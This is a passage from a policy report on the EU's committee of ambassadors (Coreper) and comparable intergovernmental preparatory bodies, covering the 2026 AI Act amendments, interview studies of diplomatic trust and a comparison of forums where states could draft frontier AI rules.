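The sample contains only laws that came into force, which is its most important gap for anyone hoping to copy Coreper. When states cannot agree, the presidency shelves the proposal and the Commission eventually withdraws it. Officials had the last word on 65% of the laws in the sample, but that is not the share of disputes they resolve, and nobody can calculate Coreper's failure rate from these figures.

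### The Seoul summit texts

The EU's preparations for the Seoul AI summit of 21–22 May 2024 show how quickly a file can progress when officials expect no debate. The summit's three texts were a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. None was legally binding, so files like this fall outside Häge's sample.

After the working party had commented on the drafts, the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) listed them as an "I/A" item, meaning that neither Coreper, the committee of ambassadors, nor ministers planned to discuss them. Telecommunications ministers were due to approve the drafts on 21 May, the day the summit opened and 13 days after the working party saw them. The EU normally handles such texts in two steps, but the Commission combined them because the hosts had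 told it late that they wanted documents signed.

Under the request, the Commission could also accept last-minute changes to the wording at the summit if they did not affect the substance and intent of the EU's positions. This is useful for any committee that prepares a summit, because it lets a delegation react without asking 27 governments again. It works best when the text is non-binding and a mistake would do little harm.

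### The 2026 amendments to the AI Act

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The urgent part would delay the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some AI safety components in products such as lifts. Those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so the officials had a firm deadline.

This file went to Coreper II because the proposal was part of a wider campaign to simplify EU law. The Council of the EU's *Antici Group on simplification* (2025) had proposed that a subgroup of the Antici Group act as the working party for such proposals. Each state would normally send one permanent delegate and one specialist in the subject under discussion. Since few diplomats understand AI, this is one practical way to bring in expertise while keeping the same diplomat from file to file.

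The presidency, then held by Cyprus, drafted a series of compromise texts. Twenty-one states sent written comments on the second, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and the subgroup was due to discuss the third on 9 March. Some changes in the third were small, such as renaming a category of systems from "Agentic AI" to "Emerging AI technologies". Others affected which authorities would supervise AI systems. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) describes a list of exceptions where national authorities, rather than the EU's AI Office, would supervise certain systems. The exceptions covered law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions, and all four are in the final law.

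On 13 March, Coreper agreed the presidency's mandate for negotiating with Parliament. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission held their first joint meeting, known as a trilogue, on 26 March. By 17 April, technical meetings had settled most of the text. Coreper revised the mandate on 22 April to give the presidency more room to negotiate on the five remaining topics, but the second trilogue on 28 April ended without agreement.

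A major obstacle was how the AI Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws. Parliament wanted to move some or all of these products to a part of the Act under which its high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. On 22 April the ambassadors had opposed this almost unanimously. Two days after the failed trilogue, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set out the presidency's latest compromise and asked how much further they would go:

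- **Option A:** offer the existing compromise, which included a way to limit the AI Act where another law had similar requirements, and nothing more.
- **Option B:** also give the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the detailed rules on such overlaps, and include quality management in them.
- **Option C:** extend those rules further, to the duties of AI providers and other companies in the supply chain.
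- **Option D:** move machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements.

The presidency was asking each government which agreements it could accept, a range that bargaining theory calls a win-set. The note was marked for restricted circulation because Parliament's negotiators would have had little reason to settle for option B if they had known that the Council was considering option D.

The third trilogue began on 6 May, and the negotiators reached a deal shortly after 4 a.m. the next day, according to Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the new law, shows that the law exempts machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission can instead add AI safety requirements under the separate machinery law. The outcome was therefore close to option D, about two weeks after almost all the ambassadors had opposed Parliament's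 demand. For other products, the deal kept the overlap mechanism from the presidency's compromise.

Coreper confirmed the deal on 13 May, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The last steps were formalities. Coreper II cleared the AI amendments on 24 June, and the ministers responsible for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted them as an A point on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *List of 'A' Items* (2026) for that meeting also included laws on scrapped vehicles and on farmers' bargaining position.

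This file would be hard to classify in a count like Häge's. The Council of the EU's 22 June note, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), listed the file as an I point for Coreper's last meeting, so under the last-level measure it might count as decided by a working party. But the ambassadors had set the negotiating limits in March and revised them in April. Under the highest-level measure, it would count as decided by Coreper, or by the ministers if they had held even one debate on the proposal.

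The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. High-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products. Adoption took just over seven months from the proposal. The process was easier because officials were amending an existing law, they had a Commission draft to work from, and no single state had a veto. They also knew that if they failed, rules they wanted to delay would take effect in August. In talks on a new frontier AI treaty, failure would usually leave each government free to carry on as before.

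## What interviews with officials show about trust, shared law and continuous contact

Council records show which committee finished a law, but not why some of its members gave way. To learn why, researchers have interviewed officials and sometimes watched them at work. Nearly all of this research is about the EU, where trust, shared law and continuous contact occur together. The most useful evidence therefore comes from parts of the EU where one of the three was weaker, and from 2020, when the pandemic interrupted contact.

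### Trust among the ambassadors

In *The Janus Face of Brussels* (2005), the political scientist Jeffrey Lewis drew on 118 interviews about Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors. The interviews took place in four rounds between 1996 and 2003. The sample included 31 ambassadors and deputy ambassadors, 32 of the diplomats who prepare their meetings, and 30 policy specialists. The rest were mostly lawyers and officials in national capitals.

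These officials described an informal exchange of favours. An ambassador who drops an objection, or persuades a reluctant home government, can expect help later, perhaps from a different colleague and on an unrelated issue. Lewis calls this "diffuse reciprocity". Nobody records the favours, so the system works only if the ambassadors trust one another to remember them.

Trust also makes it safer to speak openly. For the hardest problems, the ambassadors clear the room or talk over lunch, where nobody takes notes and even the interpreters stay outside. Experts from the capitals can't attend Coreper, and one official called them "spies". In private, an ambassador can admit which parts of an instruction matter at home and which are for show. One told Lewis about having to present a finance minister's arguments, knowing they would fail, and dropping them when nobody supported them.

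The ambassadors then have to persuade their own governments. *The Institutional Problem-Solving Capacities of the Council* (Lewis, 1998) found that instructions were often looser than they looked. Some governments told their ambassador not to take them too seriously. Others were undecided and asked the ambassador what the instructions should say. One diplomat said that the first ten lines of a report home already implied the next instruction.

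When a government would not change its position, ambassadors from other countries sometimes helped their colleague persuade it. Germany's agriculture ministry once insisted on tight quotas for farm imports from Central and Eastern Europe, although Germany also wanted those countries to join the EU. In Coreper, the British ambassador objected that the disputed produce would fit in the boot of the German ambassador's car. The Danish ambassador said it amounted to about half a potato chip per German. The German ambassador reported this opposition to Bonn, which dropped the demand.

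Most of these accounts are recollections, but Adler-Nissen, a political scientist in Copenhagen, quotes an ambassador speaking at a Coreper meeting in February 2015. The ambassador mentioned having "a very strange instruction", which made the others laugh, and then welcomed a compromise a colleague had just proposed.

### A law that any member state could have vetoed

Lewis's main case is a 1994 law that lets EU citizens vote and stand in local elections wherever in the EU they live. It needed unanimity, and most member states had to amend their constitutions to apply it. Six governments had special problems with it:

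| State | What it wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luxembourg | A minimum period of residence, because nearly 30% of the electorate would be citizens of other EU states | Accepted |
| Belgium | Limits in some municipalities, to protect the balance between language groups | Accepted |
| France | Limits on local offices that help to choose the Senate | Accepted |
| France | A cap on council seats for other EU citizens in some municipalities | Dropped |
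| Denmark | Three years' residence | Dropped |
| Greece | Luxembourg's exception, applied to single municipalities | Dropped |
| Austria | The same as Greece | Rejected |

Austria raised its request twice in Coreper. Nobody replied the first time, and the second time the German chair answered sharply that the refusal needed no explanation. Belgium waited until the others had made their cases and then asked for a closed session. Over lunch on 7 December, the ambassadors settled the Belgian exception, discussed how to justify it at home, and then telephoned their foreign ministers. The French ambassador persuaded Paris to accept the exception and to give up the cap on seats. Portugal's ambassador had instructions to reject any exception, but after a long call with the minister, Portugal abstained. Ministers formally adopted the law twelve days later.

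Lewis argues that states bargaining only for themselves would have threatened vetoes until they got their exceptions, but none did. The ambassadors judged whether each request was fair under a common principle, and those with weak arguments dropped their requests. Lewis concludes that the ambassadors had absorbed the group's standards and followed them because they thought it was right.

### Whether ordinary bargaining explains it

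Lewis knew that self-interest might produce the same behaviour, since patient players also cooperate in the repeated-game model. States also often accept a compromise because the others could outvote them, as Mintel and von Ondarza (2021) note in *Consensus per video?*, a study for the Berlin institute SWP. Lewis's interviewees called majority voting the surest way to reach consensus.

The threat of a vote can't explain the 1994 law, because it needed unanimity, but long time horizons might. Lewis accepts that Portugal abstained partly to earn goodwill for later. Other states may not have mentioned their vetoes because blocking the law would have meant missing the Maastricht Treaty's deadline of 31 December 1994. Austria had no veto because it joined the EU in January 1995, after ministers had adopted the law, so its retreat is not evidence of restraint.

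The French ambassador's behaviour is harder to explain as calculation. According to the people Lewis interviewed, the ambassador came to believe that the cap on seats was unjustified and took a risk by telling the French government so. But some interviews took place more than five years later, and diplomats may prefer to remember that a good argument persuaded them.

Lewis took some precautions against bias, such as interviewing newcomers and re-interviewing some people years later. Whatever their country, the newcomers said that they at first saw their colleagues as opponents and stuck to their instructions, but later learned that this got them little. This is good evidence that people adapt to Coreper, but newcomers who were only calculating their own advantage would adapt in the same way.

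In *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges* (2005), Zürn and Checkel reread Lewis's study and others in the same collection from both points of view. They concluded that the effects of European institutions on officials' beliefs are often weak and matter less than politics at home.

*Generosity in intergovernmental negotiations* (Naurin 2015) provides the strongest evidence against Lewis. It used interviews with 231 member state representatives who negotiated in the Council day to day, and found no sign that exposure to Brussels made them more generous. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, then the three most powerful members, were much less willing to make generous concessions than the others. Both findings could be right, because Naurin's sample included many officials besides the ambassadors, and Lewis expects the effect mainly in Coreper, where negotiation is more intense and more private.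 Even so, if the most powerful states concede least in the EU, trust among officials is unlikely to lead the United States or China to make large concessions on AI.

Both explanations allow the same exception. Lewis doubts that others would persuade the British on fiscal federalism, or that the French would open their Middle East policy to group persuasion. Governments with leading AI developers probably see frontier AI the same way. Their officials might compromise over definitions or reporting forms but not over limits on training.

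### What shared law does

The 1994 case also shows how shared law reduces the work of negotiation. The Maastricht Treaty had already given EU citizens the right to vote in local elections, so the ambassadors only had to agree on the details. Without the treaty, they would first have had to agree on whether foreigners should vote at all.

Negotiators could also judge requests against the treaty. Denmark's residence rule failed because it did not apply to Danish citizens, and the law was supposed to treat all EU citizens equally. A 1993 law on European Parliament elections had already made an exception for Luxembourg, which negotiators could copy. Because the EU has a common court, they don't need to design a new way to settle disputes for each law.

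Naurin found that officials in the Council were less generous where majority voting and binding law applied, although trust, shared law and continuous contact might be expected to make them compromise more. A likely reason is that states give up more by making a concession when a court can enforce it, which resembles Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over agreements they expect to last. Majority voting also lets the winning side pass a text without satisfying the last few states. But governments may choose binding law for the subjects they care about most, and they might be less generous on those subjects under any rules.

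Reaching agreement also doesn't require generosity. A majority can adopt a law without it, although the outvoted states don't always comply. In 2015, the EU voted to relocate refugees among its members against the wishes of four states. The decision was legally binding, but Mintel and von Ondarza report that the EU never managed to make those states comply.

Shared law does not create trust by itself. In *Administrative Rivalry in the Council’s Infrastructure*, Lewis (1999) compared Coreper with the Council's other preparatory bodies, which work under the same treaties. Only the Economic and Financial Committee came close to Coreper's level of trust and habit of compromise.

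All these comparisons are between groups of officials backed by EU law, so they can't show how a committee without any shared law would perform. States negotiating over frontier AI would be much closer to that position. For *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student project in Geneva, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts, who named a lack of legal authority as one of the main barriers to acting early, along with low political priority, poor technical knowledge and conflicting interests. The experts thought cooperation was most feasible in areas such as incident reporting and shared lists of risks. Officials could start on those without a treaty, and the work would at least give them some common definitions.

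### How contact works

Coreper's members meet weekly and stay in Brussels for about five years on average. Lewis thinks their behaviour depends more on the same people dealing with many subjects at once, in private, than on the number of meetings. An ambassador who gives way on fishing quotas can ask for help on transport.

Members of a committee on frontier AI alone could meet just as often, but they would have far fewer things to trade. They might also all care about the same clause, and then a favour on something else would not be worth much.

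Contact also brings information that official channels leave out. In *Taking trust online* (Eggeling and Versloot, 2022), a diplomat said that colleagues sometimes just phoned to ask for a country's position. The diplomat told them, but said a negotiator also needs to know where there is room to compromise. People usually reveal that in conversations outside the meeting. A British official interviewed for *A New Paradigm for EU Diplomacy?* (Maurer and Wright, 2020) similarly said that work in Brussels gets done over meals.

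Research is divided on whether those conversations must happen in person. Maurer and Wright review studies by Holmes and Wheeler, who argue that meeting face to face helps people feel empathy and read each other's intentions. Their example is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who built trust over several meetings although their countries were rivals. However, Galin, Gross and Gosalker compared electronic with face-to-face negotiation and found no significant difference in the results.

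### What changed when meetings moved to video

In March 2020, pandemic restrictions forced most of the Council's work online. The move is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of in-person contact, because governments did not choose the timing, and the negotiators and laws stayed largely the same.

Mintel and von Ondarza counted 123 formal ministerial meetings in 2020, 89 of them by video, compared with an average of 75 a year from 2011 to 2019. But on video, ministers often just read out prepared statements, couldn't easily break into smaller groups, and couldn't be sure who else was listening. In November 2020, a Dutch journalist got into a confidential video meeting of defence ministers after one of them posted part of the login details online.

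The effects on the Council's output were mixed:

| | 2019 | 2020 | First half of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directives and regulations adopted | 157 | 85 | 71 |
| Public votes in which no state voted against | 85% | 83% | 90% |
| Joint laws agreed with Parliament at first reading | 100% | Under 80% | 60% |

Part of the 46% fall in new laws in 2020 was due to the election cycle. The Council always adopts fewer laws in the year after a European election, and there was one in 2019. The 2020 figure was about 22% lower than in 2015, the same stage of the previous cycle, when the Council adopted 109. Some of that 22% drop may be part of a longer decline.

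The states continued to agree on most votes during the pandemic. No state voted against the proposal in about 81% of public votes from 2010 to 2019, so neither pandemic figure is low by comparison. However, the Council had to choose which files to take forward, and it postponed many long-term ones. If the hardest files were among them, those that reached a vote would have been easier to agree on. Leaders also met in person to take the largest decisions of the period, on the EU's seven-year budget and its recovery fund.

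Coreper's ambassadors kept meeting face to face. EIPA's *The Social Butterfly Effect*, a blog post by trainers who work with EU negotiators, says that fewer than 15% of scheduled meetings took place during the first wave of the pandemic. Most of those still attending in person were members of Coreper. The ambassadors also took on more work because officials could not travel from the capitals. The EU's committee of ambassadors for foreign and security policy stopped its normal meetings on 20 March but was meeting in person again by 8 May, when each ambassador could bring only one colleague.

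In 2020, ministers were able to work by video for a while, but their ambassadors were still meeting in person, so the year does not show what happens to Coreper without contact. Governments chose to keep those meetings going, which suggests that they thought video was a poor substitute, although they may also have worried about security.

Negotiations that had only just begun seem to have suffered more. The EU and the United Kingdom held one round of talks on their future relationship in person before switching to video. Four rounds later, they had made little progress. The EU's chief negotiator, Michel Barnier, complained that about 40 video conferences in one week did not give the same quality of discussion. Maurer and Wright point out that the issues were difficult and that such talks often start slowly anyway.

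Eggeling and Versloot have the best evidence on this question because their research began before the pandemic. They observed diplomats in Brussels for eight months between November 2018 and January 2020, continued remotely, and returned in 2021, conducting more than 80 interviews in all. Diplomats who already trusted each other could maintain that trust by phone, text message and video, but found it hard to build trust with new people online. The interviewees all worked around the Council, so even newcomers joined a group in which most people already knew the rules.

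Continuous contact also has limits unrelated to video. Hungary and Poland have sat in the Council since 2004, and their officials have met those of the other states throughout. Until 2016, the two countries cast no more than 10% of the votes against laws, but in the first half of 2021 they cast more than half of a small total. Their governments' policies had changed, which fits Zürn and Checkel's view that politics at home matters more than contact between officials.

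### Which conditions have to exist first

Officials do not have to trust each other beforehand, because Lewis describes trust as something the ambassadors build themselves through meetings, trips and lunches. An experienced participant said that a newcomer needs at least half a year to settle in. The committee as a whole may not need much longer. When the political scientist Leon Lindberg did field research in Brussels between 1959 and 1961, soon after Coreper began, its members were already arguing with their own governments for concessions to other states. Officials on an AI committee would therefore need to start meeting at least half a year before governments wanted a text.

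Governments can create continuous contact at any time by posting officials to the same city and giving them enough work, but it is harder to keep them there when no agreement is in sight.

Of the three conditions, shared law is the hardest for a committee to produce. Officials can write common definitions and reuse them across texts, but they can't give themselves a majority voting rule or a court, because governments would have to agree to those in a treaty. Naurin's results suggest that a committee could manage without majority voting, at least for drafting.

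The evidence for all three conditions has a selection problem. States that already trust one another are the most likely to set up a body like Coreper, so good cooperation inside it may result from that earlier trust. The evidence from newcomers doesn't solve this, because their governments chose to join the EU and many of their ambassadors had worked on European affairs for years before being appointed.

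The founding of the EU is a partial answer, since France and West Germany were among the states that set up Coreper in 1958, 13 years after the Second World War. But by then both governments wanted closer cooperation, and they had worked together for several years in the European Coal and Steel Community. Neither was trying to stay ahead of the other in a technology that might decide the balance of power. Cases where rivals prepared a text together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for Antarctica, are a closer match for AI.

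## Which states have standing preparatory bodies, according to their founding rules

No standing body brings the United States and China together to draft binding rules on frontier AI, though they make rules together under treaties in other fields, such as trade and aviation. Most other states with influence over AI belong to at least one committee that prepares texts for ministers or leaders, but few of these committees meet as often as Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors.

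### The bodies compared

The table below compares Coreper with twelve other bodies. Several belong to organisations with a founding treaty, including the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the South American trade bloc Mercosur, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The G7, the G20, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and BRICS (a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China) have no founding treaty.

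Resident officials live in the city where the committee meets, while travelling officials come from their capitals. The last column includes work by the ministers or leaders whose meetings the officials prepare.

| Body | Members | Legal basis | Officials | Meetings | Power to draft | Decision rule | AI work, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreper | 27 EU states | EU treaty, Article 240 | Resident, Brussels | About weekly | Prepares all ministers' business | Seeks agreement; ministers usually need a qualified majority | Changes to the AI Act |
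| Council of Europe, Ministers' Deputies | 46 states | 1949 Statute and rules of procedure | Resident, Strasbourg | About weekly | Prepare ministers' sessions and can decide for them | Unanimity, two-thirds or simple majority, by subject | New committee on digital technologies |
| Council of Europe, digital committee (CDNET) | 46 states, plus observers | Statute, Article 17; mandate ends in 2027 | Travelling | Two plenaries a year | Drafts guidance and proposals | One vote per state | Guidance on assessing AI risks |
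| Nordic Committee for Co-operation | Five states and three self-governing territories | 1962 Helsinki Treaty, as amended | Travelling | 8–10 a year | Prepares ministers' decisions | Ministers decide unanimously | Applying the AI Act; a regional AI centre |
| ASEAN, permanent representatives | 11 states | 2007 Charter | Resident, Jakarta | Not fixed in the Charter | Support ministers' bodies | Consensus | Left to digital officials |
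| ASEAN, digital senior officials | 11 states | Officials' body under the digital ministers | Travelling | Yearly, plus working groups | Prepare ministers' texts | Consensus | Hanoi declaration; AI testing framework |
| African Union, permanent representatives | 55 states | 2000 Constitutive Act, Article 21 | Resident, Addis Ababa | At least monthly | Prepare ministers' decisions | Consensus, or else two-thirds | First phase of a continental AI strategy |
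| Mercosur, Common Market Group | Five active states | 1991 and 1994 treaties | Travelling | As needed | Drafts ministers' decisions and adopts its own resolutions | Consensus with all present | Digital agenda group |
| OECD, AI working party | 38 states in 2025 | 1960 Convention | Travelling | Usually twice a year | Drafts for the OECD Council | Mutual agreement | Reporting by AI developers |
| G7 sherpas | Seven states and the EU | None | Travelling | Several a year | Draft leaders' texts | Consensus | Leaders' AI statement, 2025 |
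| G20 sherpas | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | None | Travelling | Several a year | Draft leaders' texts | Consensus | AI task force, 2025 |
| BRICS sherpas | Ten states in 2025, with Saudi Arabia's status unclear | None | Travelling | Several a year | Draft leaders' texts | Consensus | Leaders' statement on AI governance, 2025 |
| APEC senior officials | 21 economies | None | Travelling | Several a year | Draft ministers' and leaders' texts | Consensus | AI initiative for 2026–2030 |

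Most of these bodies predate the current debate about AI. According to Natorski, governments have adapted multilateral cooperation to AI by adding it to the agendas of existing bodies and by creating new forums for AI alone.

The Ministers' Deputies are the closest match to Coreper. Under the Council of Europe's *Rules of Procedure of the Committee of Ministers* (2025), each foreign minister appoints a Deputy to act when the ministers are not in session. The ministers meet once a year and the Deputies about once a week, according to the Council of Europe. The Deputies have more formal power than Coreper, because their decisions have the same force as the ministers' own, whereas Coreper cannot adopt a law. According to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers at Deputy level*, if even one Deputy thinks a matter is so politically important that ministers should handle it, the Deputies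 leave it to them. Working groups below the Deputies prepare texts for adoption, "ideally without debate", in the Council of Europe's words.

Under the founding Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), a recommendation to governments needs the unanimous support of those voting, while most other resolutions and the text of a new treaty need a two-thirds majority. The Deputies can therefore adopt a treaty more easily than a recommendation, which makes some sense because a treaty binds only the states that later ratify it. The Statute also excludes national defence from the organisation's scope, so the Council of Europe would be a poor place to prepare limits on military AI.

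Officials do the detailed work on AI one level down, in the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET). It has 46 member states and holds two three-day plenaries a year. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) require it to produce non-binding guidance documents on AI risk by fixed deadlines. Its mandate expires at the end of 2027. The Deputies can renew it, but CDNET's future is less secure than that of a committee named in a treaty.

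The African Union's Constitutive Act sets up a committee of ambassadors in Addis Ababa to prepare the meetings of the Union's Executive Council of ministers. It is the largest body in the table, with 55 states. If the ambassadors cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of them can approve a recommendation, so one government cannot delay a text indefinitely. The Council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024, whose first phase covers 2025 and 2026.

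Mercosur's Common Market Group has four full members from each country, who must include people from the foreign ministry, the economy ministry and the central bank. A committee on frontier AI might copy this arrangement, since it puts diplomats and specialists in the same delegation. The Group can adopt binding resolutions itself, but most of them take effect only once every member state has made them part of national law. A reluctant government can block a resolution at the meeting, or agree to it and then delay writing it into national law.

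In the OECD, a working party on AI governance drafts texts that go to a higher committee and then to the OECD Council. The 1960 Convention lets the Council adopt recommendations or binding decisions, and the OECD's AI principles are a recommendation. The OECD, of which China is not a member, is the only organisation in the table where the United States votes under a founding treaty that allows binding decisions.

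Sherpa meetings have no founding rules. The country holding the G7, G20 or BRICS presidency chairs them, sets the agenda and usually writes the first drafts, so a different government has the drafting advantage each year. The host can also affect who attends. In late 2025 the United States, which was taking over the G20 presidency, said it would not invite South Africa to its meetings. A government holding the Council of Europe's presidency could not exclude a member alone. Under the Council's Statute, the Committee of Ministers can suspend a member's right of representation only if the member seriously violates the Statute's principles or fails to pay its contributions.

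### The Nordic committees: similar laws and few members

The *Treaty of Cooperation between Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden* (1962), usually called the Helsinki Treaty, commits the five countries to seek "the greatest possible uniformity" in private law and to coordinate other laws where they think it appropriate. It also lets public authorities in one country write to those in another on most matters without going through the foreign ministries. An official drafting a Nordic text is therefore likely to know the other countries' rules and the people who apply them.

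The prime ministers are formally responsible for this cooperation but delegate it to ministers for Nordic co-operation, who leave daily coordination to the Nordic Committee for Co-operation. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers' *About the Nordic Committee for Co-operation (NSK)*, the committee consists of senior civil servants, meets 8–10 times a year and prepares issues for the ministers. It also oversees a secretariat in Copenhagen. Other committees of officials support ministers in particular fields. There are 12 ministerial councils, according to the Norwegian government's *Nordic cultural policy*.

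The ministers' decisions must be unanimous, although an abstention does not block them. Decisions are binding unless a country's constitution requires its parliament's approval. In that case, its government must tell the others before they decide, and no country is bound until the parliament agrees. Without this rule, a government might hide or exaggerate the need for approval, and one country might carry out a decision alone while another's parliament was still debating it.

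The treaty has no court and no majority voting on matters of substance, and many of its articles commit the parties only to "endeavour" to do something. Its shared legal framework is therefore much weaker than EU law, consisting mainly of similar national laws and a habit of consultation. Having few members probably helps too, since five states have ten bilateral relationships to manage, compared with 351 among the EU's 27.

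The Nordic rules also favour openness, whereas Coreper meets in closed session. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Rules concerning freedom of information* cover documents held by committees of senior officials and are meant to give the highest possible level of access. Officials can still talk privately by telephone, but a committee whose papers may become public would be an awkward place to explore concessions on frontier AI.

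Much of the Nordic digital work concerns existing EU laws. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are EU members, and Norway and Iceland apply much of the EU's single-market law. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also take part in the digital ministers' council. The Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024) treats trust and like-mindedness in the region as a foundation, and one of its aims is for each country to apply EU rules in the same way. Differences in application create barriers even between governments with similar laws.

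A Nordic-Baltic working group of officials has exchanged information on EU data rules since 2022, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation*. The agency's *Annotated agenda* (2025) shows that the group heard a report on supervising and implementing the EU's AI Act at its April 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Nordic ministers have gone further on digital identity, where the Nordic Council of Ministers describes work on a common certification scheme for digital wallets. The ministers also fund New Nordics AI, a centre that promotes the use of AI. Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #247 Nordic AI Centre* reports that the centre's supporters are mainly worried about competitiveness.

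The committees are not preparing for a frontier AI treaty, but they could help with one because the Helsinki Treaty calls for joint consultations on subjects before other international organisations. The five Nordic governments could bring a common text to a negotiation, perhaps with the support of the Baltic states.

### ASEAN: regular contact and little binding law

ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007) gave the group a legal framework and a committee of permanent representatives in Jakarta. Under the Charter, the ambassadors on this committee support ministerial bodies and coordinate with others. The committee resembles Coreper in form, but the Charter does not send every draft through it. An annex, which ASEAN (2026) reprinted in January, lists separate groups of officials under the ministers they serve.

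For AI, the important group is the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, whose members come from national agencies for information technology, telecommunications and digital policy. They prepare the "substantive inputs" for digital ministers and monitor what happens afterwards, according to VietnamPlus, a Vietnamese state news site. The people drafting AI texts therefore mostly work in their own capitals, while the officials who have the most contact with each other are in Jakarta, unlike in Coreper, where the same ambassadors fill both roles.

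In 2026, for example, senior officials met in Hanoi from 12 to 14 January, and the ministers met there on 15 and 16 January. The ministers adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) on their second day. They would have had little time to rewrite the text, which suggests that the officials had already done most of the work on it. The officials then held four days of working group meetings with telecommunications regulators from 29 June. According to ASEAN (2026), they discussed current activities and proposed projects.

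The Hanoi Digital Declaration of ASEAN's eleven member states puts a working group on AI governance in charge of efforts to harmonise policy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hanoi Digital Declaration (6th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting) including Artificial Intelligence commitments* (2026). It also supports cooperation through an ASEAN AI Safety Network, whose secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, as Twentytwo13's *Asean Digital Ministers’ Meeting welcomes adoption of Asean Digital Masterplan 2030* reports. The working group has also developed a regional framework for testing AI systems, according to DPEX Network's *ASEAN’s New AI and Data Frameworks Push Connectivity to Intelligence*.

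None of it creates a treaty obligation. The Centre for International Law's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) lists the declaration's entry-into-force status as "Not Applicable". ASEAN does have some binding agreements, mostly on trade. In October 2025, its economic officials reached substantial agreement on a digital economy pact that is meant to be binding.

Enforcement is weak even where members have a legal duty. Article 5 of the ASEAN Charter requires member states to carry out their obligations, by passing national laws if necessary. A serious breach goes to the leaders' summit, but ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so the accused government may be able to block any response.

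ASEAN's experience therefore gives some support to the idea that officials can produce common AI texts without a strong shared legal framework. ASEAN officials have an annual deadline, an established group of agencies, and subjects on which voluntary cooperation requires little of governments. This does not show that they could do the same for limits on training frontier models. Declarations on AI safety are easier to agree on because a government can sign one and then change almost nothing.

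### What the table means for each state

The next table lists each state's place in six of the organisations and forums.

| State | Council of Europe | OECD | G7 | G20 | BRICS | APEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Observer | Member | Member | Member | No | Member |
| China | No | No | No | Member | Member | Member |
| United Kingdom | Member | Member | Member | Member | No | No |
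| Japan | Observer | Member | Member | Member | No | Member |
| South Korea | Asked to observe CDNET | Member | No | Member | No | Member |
| India | No | No | No | Member | Member | No |
| Canada | Observer | Member | Member | Member | No | Member |
| Gulf states | No | No | No | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates | No |

The United States already takes part in preparatory committees at NATO and the Arctic Council. Its ambassador to NATO lives in Brussels and meets the other allies' ambassadors at least weekly, and NATO decides by consensus. Each member state of the Arctic Council names a Senior Arctic Official, and these officials discuss working groups' reports and make recommendations (Arctic Council, 2013). China is only an observer at the Arctic Council. On AI, American officials can attend CDNET but cannot vote.

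China's main preparatory body outside BRICS is the council of national coordinators of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members also include Russia and India. Under the organisation's 2002 charter, the council prepares the leaders' meetings and meets at least three times a year. The council is more formal than the sherpa system, but it doesn't include the United States or any of its allies on this list.

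The United Kingdom lost its seat in Coreper when it left the EU in 2020. It is still a full member of the Council of Europe, so it can vote on guidance that the United States, Japan and Canada can only comment on. CDNET elected a British official to its bureau in April 2026.

Japan works through the G7, the OECD and a series of meetings with ASEAN. The *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers’ Joint Statement* (2026), on safe and trustworthy AI, came from the ministers' fifth meeting. South Korea is outside the G7 and has looked for other forums. The Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026) records requests from South Korea and Egypt for observer status at CDNET. Canada, already an observer, told the same meeting that it was trying to speed up ratification of the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

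India belongs to the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so its officials regularly meet China's. It takes part in the OECD's wider partnership on AI but is not an OECD member. Unlike the other Asian states here, it does not take part in APEC.

Six Gulf states form the Gulf Cooperation Council. Under its 1981 charter, foreign ministers normally meet every three months and prepare the leaders' meetings, so the main preparatory body consists of ministers, with officials and technical committees working below them. Saudi Arabia has a G20 sherpa and the United Arab Emirates has a BRICS sherpa, but the Gulf states do not share a seat in either group.

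These states also have little binding AI law that officials could use as a starting point. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

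### Where the United States and China already draft together

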